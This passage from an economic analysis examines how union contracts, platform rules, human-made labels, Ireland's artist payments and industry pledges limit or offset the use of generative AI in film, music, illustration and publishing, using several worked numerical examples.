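A film studio that paid for human scripts while its rivals used AI would have higher costs. A union contract removes that disadvantage among the studios that sign it, because it binds them all. Hollywood's writers and actors both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and signed new contracts in 2026. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms that the Writers Guild of America won in 2023 and has kept.

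The contract's most important term stops a studio from paying a writer less because AI wrote the first draft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a studio pays $150,000 for an original screenplay and $50,000 for a rewrite. Without this term, it could generate a first draft with AI, hire a writer to rewrite it and save $100,000. Under the contract, that writer counts as the first writer, so the studio owes her $150,000 either way. The studio must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives her, and can't require her to use AI. She may choose to use it if the studio agrees.

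The 2026 contract runs until May 2030 and adds little on AI. According to the WGA, a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers, but the company doesn't have to pay them.

No one seems to have measured how many jobs the AI terms saved. Total employment is a poor guide because it depends on how many series studios commission, and a contract that sets writers' pay can't control that. The WGA (2025) counted 1,319 fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, a 42 percent fall reported in TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. The guild blamed cancelled cable subscriptions, cutbacks by streaming services and the studios' slowness to settle the strike.

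Actors in commercials have the clearest protection against being replaced by AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA (2025) summarizes their contract, which took effect in April 2025. The contract bars advertisers from using a synthetic performer, an AI-generated figure that passes for an unidentified human, "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser who breaks the rule must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned.

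Even permitted uses cost money. If a commercial includes a synthetic performer alongside at least one human on camera, the advertiser pays one and a half session fees into the union's benefit funds, plus the usual contributions and any applicable fees for showing the commercial. At a hypothetical session fee of $800, that is at least $1,200. The payment works much like the automation tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's model, except that the money goes to the union's funds instead of the government.

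Film studios refused a similar payment in 2026. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that people in the industry called it the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, and that the studios objected because their use of such performers was still hypothetical. Producers instead agreed that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). It must add that value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. Producers must also notify the union and bargain with it, and the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay.

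The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads SAG-AFTRA's staff, told TheWrap that the uncertainty is itself a deterrent, and that he expects the process to take about a month. Suppose a synthetic performer saves $10,000 and the producer sees a 40 percent chance that an arbitrator will award $20,000. The expected damages are $8,000, which leaves $2,000 of the saving, so she goes ahead unless the delay costs her more than that. Keeping a film crew waiting for a month can easily cost more, but a producer who starts the process early may lose nothing.

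More than 90 percent of the actors who voted approved the contract, on a turnout of about 19 percent (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The contract lasts until June 2030, so arbitrators will have to apply it to software that nobody had seen when the two sides signed.

Enforcement also depends on what the union can see. *Dream machine* (2026) relays claims by executives and insiders that studios hide their use of AI in storyboards and visual effects, partly to avoid union grievances. These claims don't show how common the practice is, but AI is easier to hide in this work than in a synthetic actor, whom millions of people may see. A storyboard, for example, need never leave the office.

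Similar terms have spread to other trades. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists later agreements in animation, sound recording and video games, and more than three dozen in newsrooms by May 2025. According to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*, the British performers' union Equity announced in November 2026 what it described as the first collective AI protections in British film and television. Illustrators who work for cafés would find it much harder to get such terms, because their clients have no association that could sign a contract, and self-employed people who agree on prices may break competition law.

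### What platforms can refuse or reward

Platforms can reduce the gain from uploading AI works, though not from using AI privately. The musician who earned an extra $798 by spending $200 on ten AI tracks would instead lose the $200 if the streaming service paid no royalties on AI tracks, whatever other musicians did. Deezer takes the milder step of leaving AI tracks out of its recommendations. In January 2026, Bandcamp, a site where fans buy music directly from artists, banned music made wholly or substantially with AI.

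A platform can cap uploads without knowing how each work was made, but a useful cap is hard to set. Since 2023 Amazon has limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 a year, more than five times the output of the romance author who reportedly released over 200 novels in a year.

Kim and colleagues suggest that art sites limit mass uploads and put AI works on separate pages. On Pixiv, a cap of ten illustrations a month would cut the average heavy AI user's output by a third, but it would also restrict the busiest human illustrators.

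Separate pages would stop AI pictures from diverting people who are looking for human work. Pixiv relies on uploaders to declare their use of AI and runs detection software to catch those who don't. The more attention uploaders lose by declaring AI use, the more reason they have to lie. Pixiv also has mixed incentives. As Kim and colleagues point out, it earns money from subscriptions, advertisements and a 10 percent commission, so AI pictures that bring in more visitors can benefit the site while human artists lose out.

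Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a bonus that needs no detector. The platform pays a fixed sum for every work whose revenue passes a threshold, however its creator made it. AI produces a great deal of some things and little of others, so the works it neglects are scarce and each earns more. In the model, a creator earns

(1 − *γ*)(*p*/*q*)^*α*

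from a work, where *γ* is the platform's share of revenue, *p* is the share of viewers who want that type of work, *q* is the share of works of that type, and *α* measures how strongly scarcity raises earnings.

Suppose a site sells pictures of dogs, *α* is 0.5, and a picture earns its creator $12 when supply matches demand. Otterhounds interest 10 percent of viewers but appear in only 2.5 percent of AI pictures. If everyone uses AI, demand for otterhounds is four times supply, so each otterhound picture earns √4 = 2 times $12, or $24. Drawing one by hand takes $15 worth of an illustrator's time, which leaves her $9. An AI picture costs nothing and earns about $11.80 on average, so she uses AI too.

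Suppose the site now adds $5 for every picture that earns at least $20. A hand-drawn otterhound then leaves the illustrator $14, which is more than she would make using AI. Other illustrators start drawing otterhounds by hand too, and the pictures become less scarce until each earns about $22 and drawing by hand pays the same as using AI. By then, about 30 of every 1,000 pictures on the site are otterhounds, instead of 25.

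The site pays about $150 in bonuses to get those five extra drawings, because the other 25 otterhounds are AI pictures that also qualify. If it keeps 40 percent of revenue, the better match with demand earns it only about $19. A small bonus can pay for itself if the site keeps two-thirds of revenue, as the picture library did, and AI is rarely used to draw the breed. Similarly, Chaimanowong finds that a flat bonus on a site without AI raises profit only if *γ* is greater than *α*. Major platforms typically keep 30 to 45 percent of revenue.

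Funds that pay contributors for each work they supply can encourage people to submit AI works in bulk, but the bonus avoids this problem. Chaimanowong also cites research by Yuan and others, who propose that platforms instead charge creators for using AI. They argue that without a charge, AI use spreads among weak creators and drives strong ones away. Such a charge would directly reduce the private gain from using AI, but only if creators had to use the platform's own software or admitted to using someone else's.

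### What is a human-made label worth?

Labeling work as human-made can make it more valuable to the buyer. To change the café owner's choice, a label on her poster would have to bring in $140 more from customers who care how the poster was made.

People tend to rate work lower when they believe AI made it. In six experiments reported in 2023, Horton, White and Iyengar found that people valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made. But people may still pay as much for work they rate lower. In an experiment that Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College described in 2025, everyone read the opening of the same AI-written story, but some were told that a human novelist had written it. Those who knew AI had written it rated the story lower, but they were willing to give up as much money and time to read the rest as those who were told a human had.

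Sales on the picture library also suggest that many buyers won't pay a premium for human-made images, since labelled AI images sold well at the same price as the rest. A business that needs a picture of a tennis ball presumably cares less about its origin than someone buying a print for the living room. Labels are therefore more promising for novels, prints and albums, whose buyers may want a connection with the person who made them.

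False labels threaten even that market. Suppose buyers would pay $15 more for a print they knew an artist had drawn by hand, and drawing it costs her $12 more than generating it. She then earns an extra $3 by drawing it and labeling it honestly. If a third of the labels are false and buyers know it, they will pay only $10 extra, so the honest artist loses $2 on each print, while a seller who labels a generated print as hand-drawn still gains $10. Honest artists leave first, which makes the label even less trustworthy.

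The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. Authors sign an agreement that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor help such as spelling checks, and the guild can act against misuse because it controls the mark. This makes false claims riskier, but the guild still has to detect them. Labels on AI works don't solve the problem either, because a work without a label may still be AI-made. Chaimanowong notes that people can remove some of these labels by editing a picture or taking a screenshot.

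### What Ireland's payments to artists achieved

Governments can make it easier for artists to stay in business without intervening in the buyer's choice. In 2022 Ireland began paying 2,000 artists and other creative workers €325 a week, or about €16,900 a year. The government chose them by lottery from more than 8,000 eligible applicants and followed another 1,000 as a comparison group. Because chance alone decided who got the money, this is stronger evidence than most comparisons in this field.

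The consultancy Alma Economics evaluated the scheme for the government in 2025. Recipients' income from the arts rose by more than €500 a month on average, while their income from other work fell by about €280. They seem to have used the money to spend more of their working time on art. Alma Economics estimated the benefits at €1.39 for every euro of public cost, but most of that was the value it assigned to the artists' own improved well-being. Gains to audiences were much smaller. The government announced in October 2025 that it would make the scheme permanent.

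The payments don't reduce anyone's gain from using AI, so the café owner would still generate her poster. But her illustrator might be able to stay in business with fewer commissions. In the invented market of ten illustrators, each illustrator's presence was worth $20 a year to each of 1,000 buyers, or $20,000 in total. If we treat euros and dollars as equal, a grant of 16,900 would be worth it for those buyers if it kept an illustrator who would otherwise leave. But if half the recipients would have stayed anyway, each illustrator kept costs 33,800, which is more than the benefit to the buyers alone.

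Such payments also reach beginners who could not live on spot illustrations at $40 each, if the rules let them apply. The Irish trial didn't test whether the payments counter the effects of AI. It began before ChatGPT came out, and its evaluation compared artists with one another without measuring whether the scheme changed the variety of work available to the public.

### Which pledges hold?

A pledge can make one buyer's restraint depend on whether others show it too. Suppose the 1,000 poster buyers consider a pact to keep hiring illustrators. Each signer gives up $140, and each signature spares every signer 20 cents of harm, so signers come out ahead if more than 700 people sign. If the pact took effect only once 800 had signed, each of them would be $20 better off.

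Those who refused to sign would do even better, because they would get the same $160 benefit and keep their $140. Signers would also be tempted to cheat, because nobody checks a café's invoices. This is why public promises about AI come mainly from companies and communities that other people watch closely.

Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the fantasy card game *Magic: The Gathering*, told its artists in December 2023 not to use generative AI in finished work. The following month it released a promotional picture, denied using AI to make it, and then admitted that AI-generated elements had slipped in. The pledge failed, but fans noticed within days and the company had to correct itself. This kind of check depends on fans who examine the pictures closely, and posters for junk hauling have no comparable group.

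In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used generative AI during development. The organisers could enforce their rule because they controlled the prizes, but the withdrawal had little effect on the market, since the game had already sold millions of copies.

Other promises depend on who is in charge. Jim Lee, the president of DC Comics, said in October 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated stories or art as long as he and its general manager ran it. A successor could decide otherwise, particularly if rivals had cut their costs by then.

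*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a survey in which 85 percent of visual artists completely refused to use AI. But the café owner can generate a poster without an illustrator's cooperation, so a boycott by illustrators doesn't make generating one more expensive. It can even make AI more attractive to her if it leaves illustrators slower and more expensive than they might have been.

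Ostrom's conditions for managing a shared resource help explain why rules last in some of these settings and not in others. The table compares three of them.

| Condition | Actors' film contract | Belfast artists' market | Posters for small businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows who is bound | Studios that signed | Members and stallholders | No list of buyers exists |
| Users can watch one another | Yes on screen, less so in the office | Yes, at the stalls | Hardly at all |
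| Someone can impose a penalty | An arbitrator can award damages | The collective can refuse a stall | Nobody |
| Those affected can change the rule | Every four years, through bargaining | Whenever the members agree | No forum exists |
| The law recognises the arrangement | Yes, under labour law | Yes, as the market's organiser | Competition law may forbid it |

The differences depend on who can set rules for a group as well as on its size. Hollywood is a large industry, but a few employers and well-organised unions do the bargaining. A global picture site has millions of users, but its owner can impose a rule on all of them. No owner or organisation can set rules for poster buyers, so only a law or a change in price is likely to affect what they buy. The Belfast ban covers only what artists sell at one market, so shoppers can still buy AI-made prints elsewhere.

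### Who bears the cost of restraint

Someone has to pay for every commission that a rule preserves. If a binding pact covered the café owner at 5 cents of harm per poster, she would give up $140 to avoid $50 of harm. Under such a rule, the San Francisco couple with the AI-illustrated menu might have had no pictures on it, whereas the expense would be trivial for a large chain.

Job protections can also outlast their purpose. *The Social Impact of Generative LLM-Based AI* (2024) describes how American railway firemen, who had tended the boilers of steam engines, kept their jobs for 26 years after the railways had fully switched to diesel. The delay gave many firemen time to train as engine drivers or find other work, but the railways paid for jobs they no longer needed, and their customers presumably bore some of the cost. An agreement that protects today's illustrators could similarly keep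 prices high for decades without training anyone new.

Bans also exclude some creators. A writer with an injured hand might use an image generator to turn her script into a comic that she could neither draw nor afford to commission. Unlike a ban, a separate section for AI works would at least let her find an audience.

Rules that depend on detection also punish people who never used AI. Suppose a site receives 10,000 works, 500 of them made with AI, and its detector catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of human works. It flags 475 AI works and 95 human ones, so one in six flagged works was made without AI. An illustrator may be able to clear her name with sketches and working files, but a novelist who types straight into a finished draft has less evidence to offer, and a beginner has no earlier books for comparison.
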